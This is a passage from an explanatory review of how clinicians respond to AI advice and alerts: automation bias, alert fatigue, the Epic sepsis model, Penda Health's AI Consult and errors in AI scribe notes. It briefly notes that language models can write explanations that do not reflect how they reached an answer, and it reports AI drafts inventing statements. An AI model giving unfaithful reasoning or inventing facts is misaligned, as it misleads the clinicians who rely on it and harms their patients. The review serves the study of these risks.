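Many of the radiologists who rejected a wrong diagnosis did not find the right one. Suppose they see 100 cases in which the AI gives step-by-step reasoning. The AI is right in 80, and they accept at least 72 of those diagnoses. They reject about 14 of the 20 wrong ones. Correcting more than eight of those 14 would have made them more accurate than the AI, but Spitzer and colleagues report that the AI alone did better than every group of radiologists. The radiologists therefore rejected about 70% of the AI's errors, but their catch rate, which counts only the errors they corrected, was about 40% at most.

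Whenever GPT-4 reached a wrong diagnosis, its explanation was wrong too, so the radiologists could not catch the error by noticing sound reasoning that contradicted the conclusion. Language models can also write reasons that don't reflect how they reached an answer. A radiologist can check such an explanation against the scan, but cannot assume that a convincing argument makes the answer more likely to be right.

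The list did worst, which is surprising because doctors routinely list several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete and discourage radiologists from thinking of a sixth. They cite older research in which people judged the completeness of fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways something can fail. The comparison between formats is rough because radiologists faced different errors in each group. The AI was wrong on four of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning, five with a plain diagnosis and seven with the list. Some radiologists would also have reached the AI's wrong diagnosis on their own.

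### Training physicians to question the AI

Training might teach clinicians to check explanations more critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

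Physicians who received the unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on average for their diagnoses, evidence and next steps, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed set also lowered the share of cases in which the physician's first-choice diagnosis was correct, from 90.5% to 76.1%.

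These averages include the three cases on which both groups received the same advice. If the errors did not lower scores on those, the adjusted loss on the other three cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If wrong advice affected only the physicians who saw it, their loss on those three cases was closer to 40 points.

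The course did not fully protect physicians from bad advice. It may still have helped, but the trial cannot show whether it did because every participant had taken it. The trial also had no group that worked without AI. Physicians given wrong advice did worse than those given good advice, but part of that gap is the help that good advice provides. If physicians would have scored 60% on the three altered cases working alone, 85% with good advice and 57% with wrong advice, then 25 of the 28 points would be the missed benefit of good advice, and wrong advice would have caused very few errors.

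In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that uniform suspicion of AI is the wrong remedy and that wrong information from a colleague would mislead physicians in the same way. The trial can't rule out the second claim, because all the advice came from ChatGPT. Testing it would require another group of physicians who receive the same wrong recommendations in the same words but are told that a colleague wrote them. If performance fell by the same amount in both groups, the cause would be a general tendency to accept plausible advice, and a course about AI would address the wrong problem. A third group given no advice would show how many errors the recommendations induced.

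Physicians might even find a colleague's mistake harder to reject. In the Swedish screening trial, consensus panels recalled women more often when two radiologists had flagged them than when one radiologist and an AI had. But even if AI advice misled physicians no more than a colleague's advice did, hospitals would have reason to worry about it, because one model can repeat the same mistake for patients across many hospitals.

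The objection to making clinicians more suspicious of all advice is sound. In the opening example, clinicians who became more suspicious lost nine correct answers for each extra error they rejected. Suspicion helps only if the AI is often wrong, if accepting its errors does much more harm than discarding its good advice, or if suspicious clinicians check the case more thoroughly and so discard mainly bad advice.

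### Warnings that the tool is fallible

A strong warning sometimes leads people to check more thoroughly. In 2023, psychologists at the University of Warwick reported three experiments in which volunteers with no medical training searched mammograms for cancers the researchers had inserted. Red boxes correctly marked 60% of the cancers, but some boxes appeared in the wrong place. In each experiment, half of the 40 participants read that the boxes were very helpful, and the other half read about the harm the boxes could do.

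In the first experiment, a warning that using the boxes incorrectly could cause people to miss a cancer made no difference. In the second, some participants read that the boxes were often wrong and that they should ignore them, while others read praise for the boxes. The warned participants missed fewer cancers when a box was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms over healthy tissue. They did not miss significantly more cancers when the box was right.

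This result supports strong warnings, because participants became better at separating cancer from healthy tissue on wrongly marked images. But ignoring a correct box would have done little harm in this study, because the researchers had chosen cancers that were easy to recognise once a person looked at them. A radiologist who ignores a correct mark on a faint cancer may never recognise the cancer. The study also had no group without a message, so the praise could explain part of the difference.

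The warning did not help participants find cancers that had no box. It also did not reduce misses in the third experiment, where only one image in ten contained a cancer, although it still reduced false alarms. Experienced breast radiologists already reject many false marks and lose most accuracy on unmarked cancers, which are rare in screening. If the warning affected radiologists as it did these volunteers, it would mainly address the errors that radiologists already handle best.

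### A rating for each recommendation

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, combined a general warning with a signal that varied from case to case. In their trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors, as in the same team's earlier trial. This time all the physicians received the same recommendations, but half also saw a two-part "nudge".

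The first part was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, shown above every recommendation. The second was a numerical rating of the recommendation with a red, orange or green light. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the system averaged confidence ratings of the recommendation from three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher, and green only if all three ratings were 100%.

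Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), as Qazi and colleagues report. This figure covers all six cases together, so it doesn't reveal how much physicians gained on the wrong recommendations or whether they lost anything on the correct ones.Half of the advice in the trial was wrong, so if the nudge cost nothing on correct advice, it raised scores on the wrong recommendations by about 15 points. If it cost five points on correct advice, the gain on the wrong recommendations must have been about 20. The second possibility would matter a great deal in practice. With an AI that is wrong in 10% of cases, the same nudge would lower the average score:

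0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.5 points

The nudge may instead have raised scores on both kinds of case, if a good rating led physicians to accept good advice they would otherwise have doubted. The trial also can't separate the effects of the light and the accuracy figure, because every physician in the treatment group saw both.

The light can help physicians distinguish good advice from bad only if it is red more often when the advice is wrong. Suppose 10% of recommendations are wrong, and the light is red for 60% of those and 10% of the correct ones. A recommendation with a red light then has a 40% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for recommendations overall. If the light is red for 10% of both, it gives no information about whether the advice is wrong, and physicians who follow it reject advice at random.

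The errors in the trial may have been easier for the rating models to spot than ordinary ones, because the researchers had inserted them and the models had not made them. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be rating the advice of ChatGPT-5.1, and might approve a mistake for the same reason it made it. The other two models may also share some of its errors. If the light were red for only 20% of such mistakes, a red light would raise the chance of an error from 10% to 18%, and the absence of one would lower it only to 9%. A physician who relaxed whenever the light wasn't red would be like a radiologist who trusts an unmarked mammogram.

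### Noticing the conflict and following the AI anyway

A display can make clinicians doubt a recommendation without changing what they do. Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast imaging reports. Each report came with an AI's estimate of cancer risk and a short interpretation. Half of the time, the estimate was wrong by at least 33 percentage points. The residents assigned a BI-RADS category, chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or routine screening, and rated their confidence in the estimate from 1 to 5.

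Residents rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at a median of 2, compared with 4 for the correct ones. Yet they chose the right management less often when the estimate was wrong (67.3% of cases) than when it was correct (84.0%). In 19.4% of the cases that they categorised correctly despite a wrong estimate, they changed the management to follow the AI. In these cases they had recognised what the findings meant but still acted on the AI's number, which Atman and colleagues call a delegation of responsibility.

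The team also reports that residents chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations, and concludes that the AI influences management more than categorisation. Both claims are hard to reconcile with the totals. When the AI's estimate was wrong, residents chose the right management in 101 of 150 evaluations and the right category in 93, so right management with a wrong category must have been more common than the right category with wrong management. The 19.4% may still reflect a real failure, but the study doesn't show that wrong estimates affect residents' management decisions more than their categories.

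Training in breast imaging made residents much less susceptible to wrong estimates. Wrong estimates lowered the share of cases managed correctly from 77.3% to 45.3% among residents in their first three years, but only from 90.7% to 89.3% among fourth- and fifth-year residents, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation. On the cancer cases, where a wrong estimate was too low, the junior residents' share fell from 92% to 48%. The senior residents were also less confident than the juniors in the wrong estimates (a median of 1 compared with 3) and more confident in the correct ones (5 compared with 4).

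The senior residents could judge each estimate against the findings, a skill that a course about AI does not by itself teach. However, they differed from the juniors in years of general experience as well as in the rotation. The cases were written reports without images, and the wrong estimates were far from the truth. A senior resident might have more trouble with an estimate only slightly too low, or with a cancer that no report had described.

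### Which displays depend on the case

A display can help clinicians reject bad advice without also rejecting good advice if it shows something different when the AI is wrong than when it is right. The table sorts the measures by what they can reveal about an individual answer.

| What the clinician receives | Does it vary from case to case? | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| General warning, accuracy figure or course on AI | No | None directly, though the clinician may check more |
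| Warning about a type of patient or scan | Between types | Errors concentrated in that type |
| The AI's own risk or confidence score | Yes | Errors where the score conflicts with the findings or signals doubt |
| Heat map | Yes | Errors where the AI relied on the wrong part of the image |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Yes | False facts and faulty steps that the clinician can check |
| Ranked list of diagnoses | Yes | Errors where a lower-ranked diagnosis fits better |
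| Rating by other AI models | Yes | Errors that those models don't share |

Tailoring the output to each patient is not enough to expose wrong advice. The risk estimates in Atman and colleagues' study differed for every patient, but wrong estimates looked just like right ones, and junior residents lacked the knowledge to distinguish them. The ranked lists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment were also specific to the patient, yet radiologists accepted most of the wrong diagnoses that appeared at the top.

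Warnings about particular groups of patients have had less attention than general warnings, although a hospital that monitors its AI could write them from its own records. The clinicians in Jabbour's study might have gained little from being told that AI can be biased, because that gave them no reason to doubt one prediction more than another. If a hospital knows that its AI reports pneumonia too often in patients over 80, it can show a warning only for those patients. Clinicians would then have a reason to recheck those predictions, and could keep accepting the AI's advice about other patients.

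## Alerts that interrupt and alerts that are ignored

A warning that appears only for patients over 80 is useful as long as clinicians keep reading it. Prescribing and monitoring systems already produce many patient-specific warnings, and clinicians dismiss most of them. Alert fatigue can start as a sensible reaction to alerts that are rarely right.

Suppose software warns of a condition that 2% of patients have, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Among 1,000 patients, 20 have the condition and 980 don't:

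true alerts = 20 × 0.8 = 16

false alerts = 980 × 0.1 = 98

positive predictive value = 16 ÷ (16 + 98) ≈ 14%

About six out of seven of the software's 114 alerts are false. Acting on every alert is therefore worthwhile only if the benefit of acting on a true one is more than about six times the harm of acting on a false one. Alerts that prompt a blood test for a deadly infection easily meet that standard. But if the alerts are meant to make doctors withhold a useful drug because of a mild interaction, a doctor who dismisses all 114, including the 16 true ones, may do more good than one who follows them all.

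Clinicians would do better to judge each alert, but at a minute per alert, they would spend about seven minutes for each true one. Suppose that two clinicians each override 100 of the 114 alerts. The first reads them carefully and accepts 14, all of them true. The second accepts 14 at random, of which about two are true. Both have an override rate of 88%, but the first helps about seven times as many patients.

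### The Epic sepsis model and its replacement

Epic, which makes electronic medical records, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* gives the model's sensitivity as 33% and its positive predictive value as 12%. In 1,000 such stays, the model would flag about 190 patients, 23 of them with sepsis, and miss another 47 who had it.

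Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the evaluation team attributes the difference to Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes. Results also varied between hospitals, with the model's AUC ranging from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

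Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. With the threshold set to flag 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new model had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

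The new model is clearly better, but most of its alerts are still false. It recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to assess or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduces the total but doesn't make the alerts more accurate.

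The new model also misses many patients. In the first hour, it can't give a reliable score without a blood count, and 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases met the definition before it could give one. At the University of Michigan, where the share was 30%, a threshold that flags 60% of the remaining cases would flag only about 42% of all sepsis cases.

Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

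### Overload and habituation

Clinicians may ignore alerts because they receive too many to sort through, or because they have grown used to seeing the same one. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) calls the first explanation cognitive overload and the second desensitization. A hospital can relieve overload by removing uninformative alerts, but it would counter desensitization by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

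Ancker and colleagues compared the explanations using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

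Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference.

At that rate, adding reminders can reduce the number that clinicians act on. Suppose they accept 20% when there are three per visit, which is close to the typical figures in the study. With *n* reminders per visit:

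reminders accepted per visit = *n* × 0.20 × 0.7^(*n* − 3)

This gives 0.60 accepted reminders per visit with three reminders, 0.56 with four and 0.49 with five. The calculation assumes that the extra reminders cause the fall in acceptance, but Ancker and colleagues only compared clinicians with one another. Those who received more reminders may have had sicker patients with more urgent problems.

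To look for desensitization, the team followed six new reminders. If clinicians grew used to a reminder, acceptance should have peaked early and then fallen. This happened with only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, probably because patients seen later in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitization. Ancker and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

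Clinicians who had overridden a drug alert once overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient. It is hard to tell whether they had stopped reading the alert or had decided correctly the first time and had no reason to change their minds. Showing the alert again wastes their time either way, so removing repeats is a sensible remedy.

### What override rates leave out

Ancker and colleagues cite a 2006 review in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. In their own data, clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts. *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2026), a review of randomized trials, reports a similarly wide range, with clinicians following between 17% and 74% of the advice from medication systems.

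None of these rates measures how often clinicians were right, because each counts overrides of false alerts, where the clinician caught the software's error, together with overrides of correct ones. Separating the two requires a review of each patient's case, which Ancker and colleagues could not do for the more than one million alerts they studied. They do describe a small review in which experts looked for inappropriate overrides of drug interaction alerts. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of less important alerts that arrived at the same time.

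### Prescribers who obey false alerts

People who receive few alerts can make the opposite mistake and act on a false one. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, the system that failed to warn medical students about a dangerous drug also raised a false alert about a safe and necessary one. Students left out the safe drug in 64.3% of cases, compared with 7.4% when the system gave no alerts. The false alert therefore caused most of these commission errors.

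The researchers had told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong, that they should always check the built-in drug reference, and that they should trust the reference if it disagreed with an alert. The alerts gave direct access to the reference. The students still caught only 36% of the false alerts. Neither interruptions nor having eight drugs to prescribe instead of three made a significant difference.

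The students did tell true alerts from false ones to some extent, since they overrode only a few of the correct alerts. Ancker's clinicians, by contrast, overrode more than 99% of drug alerts. The students were inexperienced and saw at most one alert per patient, each about an apparently serious danger. The clinicians received around 1,000 drug alerts a year and had little reason to expect the next one to matter. The students mainly risked obeying a false alert, while the clinicians mainly risked dismissing a true one.

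### An alert that almost blocked the order

If clinicians dismiss alerts too easily, a hospital can make the alerts harder to dismiss. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a randomized trial of a hard-to-dismiss alert among 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals. The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes dangerous bleeding much more likely in people who take warfarin.

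When a clinician tried to prescribe one drug to a patient already taking the other, a window appeared and the system refused the order. To proceed, the clinician had to phone the pharmacy or record that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. In the control group, pharmacists phoned clinicians about the risk, as they had before the trial.

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 times the control group would have received one. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined. This decline looks more like desensitization than anything in Ancker's data does.

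The hospital's ethics board stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed or prevented needed treatment for four of the 52 patients it involved. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, didn't receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The board had originally been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether denying it to the control group was ethical.

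The trial's main measure could not have revealed the delays in treatment, because it counted an alert as a success whenever the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, even if the patient urgently needed it. The researchers found the delays only because they checked for them every month. They did not establish whether the alert prevented enough bleeding to outweigh the delays.

In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom recommends reserving these alerts for situations with no alternative, such as when a pregnant woman is prescribed isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects. Most alerts are less drastic, and clinicians often benefit from them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviewed 69 studies, almost all of which reported better prescribing. Patient outcomes did not always improve. In one study, surgical infections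 rose after the introduction of an alert meant to shorten antibiotic treatment in heart surgery.

### Tools that clinicians have to open

A hospital can avoid interrupting clinicians by letting them decide when to consult the AI. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, tested one such tool, SHAKED, in a hospital emergency department. SHAKED uses several language models. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports that the study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate.

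Doctors' use of the tool nevertheless fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Each additional hour on shift lowered a doctor's odds of opening it by 28%. A doctor with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance after four hours and a 10% chance after eight. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

Yesil attributes the decline within shifts to fatigue, but doctors may also have had more patients waiting or fewer new decisions to make. They were more likely to use the tool for radiology consultations, which suggests that they still opened it when they expected it to help. The decline doesn't necessarily conflict with Ancker and colleagues' finding that workload made no difference, because Ancker's team counted visits over a year and could not tell how busy a clinician was at a given moment.

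Nothing interrupted the doctors, so this isn't alert fatigue in the usual sense. Pathologists responded differently when they had only ten seconds to estimate tumour cells, giving the AI's figure more weight. Hurried clinicians may be less likely to open an optional tool but more likely to accept an answer already on the screen.

### Interrupting only for serious concerns

Most patients at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In 2024 they could click a button to have a language model review a visit, but they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda therefore replaced this optional tool with AI Consult, which runs automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the new tool, in which the AI checks the clinician, reversing their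 usual roles.

The clinician records the patient's symptoms, examination, tests, diagnosis and treatment as usual, and GPT-4o reviews the record each time the clinician finishes a part. A green tick means the review found no concerns. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern that the clinician can choose to read. A red result opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can still leave the decision unchanged.

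Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. An alert can also come too early. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose.

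Penda also had to adjust the threshold for a red result. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and blood pressure, justified an interruption. Missing details of the patient's history initially did too, but this produced so many red results that Penda relaxed the rule. In one early version, acknowledging a red alert started another check, which could set off a chain of inappropriate pop-ups.

In early 2025 Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 outside physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much less often clinicians with AI Consult made a clinically meaningful error after the first month, and the error rate by the colour of the AI's final result. The AI also produced a colour for clinicians without the tool, but they never saw it.

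| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Error rate after red | Error rate after yellow | Error rate after green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 10.3% | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colours were informative about the history, diagnosis and treatment, but not about the choice of tests. The raters still found a meaningful error in a fifth of the diagnoses and a third of the treatment plans that ended green. Some of these may reflect differences of opinion, because two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

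In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) use the term "AI Omission Trust" for treating the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is safe. They offer no new data, but their concern matches the mammography experiments in which readers missed unmarked cancers. Penda added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear. The tick saves them time, but it could reassure them when the AI has missed something.

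At first, the red alerts changed little. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with at least one serious warning unresolved, although only one group could see the warnings. Penda then made the tool faster, had respected colleagues coach clinicians, and showed each clinician how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with others'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could be due to chance, and 12.7% afterwards.

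Clinicians also learned to avoid triggering the warnings. In the group with the tool, the share of visits where the AI's first result was red for any part of the record fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the group without it.

The rate of unresolved warnings is a risky target, however, because it counts rightly rejecting a bad warning as a failure and following bad advice until the red alert clears as a success. Penda's managers had reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good, so encouraging clinicians to heed them was reasonable. With a less accurate AI, the same coaching could produce more commission errors.

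OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and helped analyse it. The raters saw only the written records, so some of the improvement could reflect more complete notes rather than better care.

### Better records without a clear gain for patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examines the larger question of whether patients recovered more often with AI Consult. It reports the randomized Kenyan trial mentioned above, which began days after the earlier study ended and included 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics.

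Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose clinicians did not. Treatment failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group.

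Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to find a halving of treatment failure, so it could reliably detect only a very large benefit. Detecting a 13% reduction in failure, matching the reduction in treatment errors in the earlier study, would require about 45,000 patients in each group, and more after allowing for differences between clinicians. Independent physicians did rate diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool, as in the earlier study.

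Six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and how clinicians responded to them. The panel judged 91.8% of the alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 71.6%.

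That last figure includes more than inappropriate overrides. Clinicians rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed some or all of it. In most cases, the problem was that clinicians acted only partly on advice that was usually good.

More than 90% of the alerts here were sound, so a high rate of false alerts can't explain this. In the opening example, only 14% of alerts were true, and ignoring most of them could be reasonable. A clinician with a queue of patients may still consider the action a sound alert recommends unimportant. The trial also gave clinicians no added incentive to heed the alerts, whereas the earlier study had relied on coaching and comparisons between colleagues to reduce unresolved warnings. Even with that encouragement, the earlier study did not establish a benefit to patients.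 Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of its patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had not answered the follow-up call.

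## Reviewing notes, messages and summaries drafted by AI

At Penda's clinics, clinicians wrote the record and the AI commented on it. When an AI drafts a note, letter or message, the clinician checks the draft, and any mistake they miss stays in the text they sign.

A recommendation usually gives the clinician one answer to accept or reject, but a discharge letter may contain 40 statements, nearly all of them correct, and the clinician has to find the one that is wrong. Language models write false statements as fluently as true ones, so the clinician can't identify errors by their style. If the draft leaves something out, the clinician can notice only by remembering the missing fact or checking the record or the conversation.

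### What it takes to catch an error

The table sorts errors by what a reader needs to notice them. The examples come from an invented discharge letter for the woman who had breast surgery.

| Type of error | Example | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction within the text | One paragraph puts the operation on the left breast and another on the right | The letter alone |
| Conflict with medical knowledge | The dose of a painkiller is one that no adult should take | General medical knowledge |
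| Conflict with the record or conversation | The dose of a blood pressure drug is a normal one, but twice what she takes | Her record, or a memory of the visit |
| Absence of a needed fact | The letter doesn't mention that she takes warfarin | Her record or a memory of the visit, and an idea of what the letter should contain |

Errors in real AI drafts range from absurd to nearly invisible. Many come from AI scribes, which record the conversation between clinician and patient and draft a note of the visit. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language scribe that turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into the Dutch for "plant care", which any doctor would notice. The scribe also wrote "continue chemotherapy" as advice in a cardiology note after a patient talked about their cancer. The cardiologist would know they had given no such advice, but a colleague reading the note later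 might not.

Some wording is harder to classify. In a simulated consultation, a psychiatrist asked whether the patient could hear any voices, and the scribe wrote that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The psychiatrist was pleased with the clinical wording, but Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* that such a phrase can imply a formal assessment the clinician never made.

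### How many errors the drafts contain

Studies of draft quality count the errors in drafts before review. They don't measure how many of those errors the reviewer catches, and their results depend heavily on what counts as an error.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, which produced 565 notes. They found 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 passed a filter for importance. Two AI models from different families then tried to refute each of these, and 618 survived. Depending on the standard applied, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a verified failure. In one consultation, two of the products recorded a treatment as given although the clinician had explicitly retracted that statement, an error that a reader who wasn't there would have no reason to suspect.

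Summaries written from medical records have similar problems. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports on GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. Only 33% had no errors, 42% contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant. The omissions were mostly in the history and physical examination, while invented information was most common in the plan for the patient's care. Most of the errors were minor, scoring an average of 0.57 out of 7 for potential harm. Newer models may make fewer errors.

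Errors by AI scribes also reach patients' records in ordinary practice. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found mistakes in drug names and diagnoses. Twenty-seven AI scribes are in use, and none has to meet the rules for medical devices, so more of the checking falls to the clinician who signs the record.

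### How many errors reviewers catch

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department that provides the most direct evidence on reviewers. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive discharge documents either assembled by staff from standard templates or drafted by a language model and then reviewed by clinicians. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts. The researchers compared the AI drafts with the final versions to see which of the model's errors remained.

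| Error in the AI draft | Number | Corrected before signing | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition that the record didn't support | 22 | 18 | 82% |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 | 27% |

Both kinds of error conflict with the patient's record, so the need to consult the record can't explain the difference. An unsupported addition introduces something new, which may look unfamiliar to a doctor who has just treated the child. A wrong expansion replaces a true statement. If a model turns "MS" into "multiple sclerosis" when it stood for "mitral stenosis", a narrowed heart valve, the sentence still reads like ordinary medical history.

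With only 22 errors of each kind, the catch rates are imprecise. The true rates could be roughly 61% to 93% for additions and 13% to 48% for expansions, and these ranges could be wider if the model made the same mistake in several documents. Some clinicians may also have noticed a wrong expansion but not fixed it. No discrepancy in the final medical records was rated as serious, but with only 58 AI-assisted records, the true rate of serious discrepancies could be as high as about 5%. Families understood the documents equally well in both groups.

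Physicians did worse when they reviewed replies to patients' messages. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 messages. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average, and only one physician fixed all four. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed each flawed draft. Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

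The catch rate in this simulation was therefore about one in three. That figure comes from only four errors, and the physicians had never met the patients, so they couldn't check the text against their own memories. The study also had no group that wrote replies without a draft. Some physicians might have left out the same warning without the AI, in which case the draft didn't cause the omission.

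Junior clinicians caught even fewer errors in a September 2026 study that Ashoo describes. They detected 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the stakes for the simulated patient were higher, which counts against the view that responsibility makes clinicians check more closely.

Older evidence is more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition often produces a wrong word that looks odd in its sentence. Language models tend to produce sentences that make sense even when they are wrong, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of their errors.

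### What clinicians change before they sign

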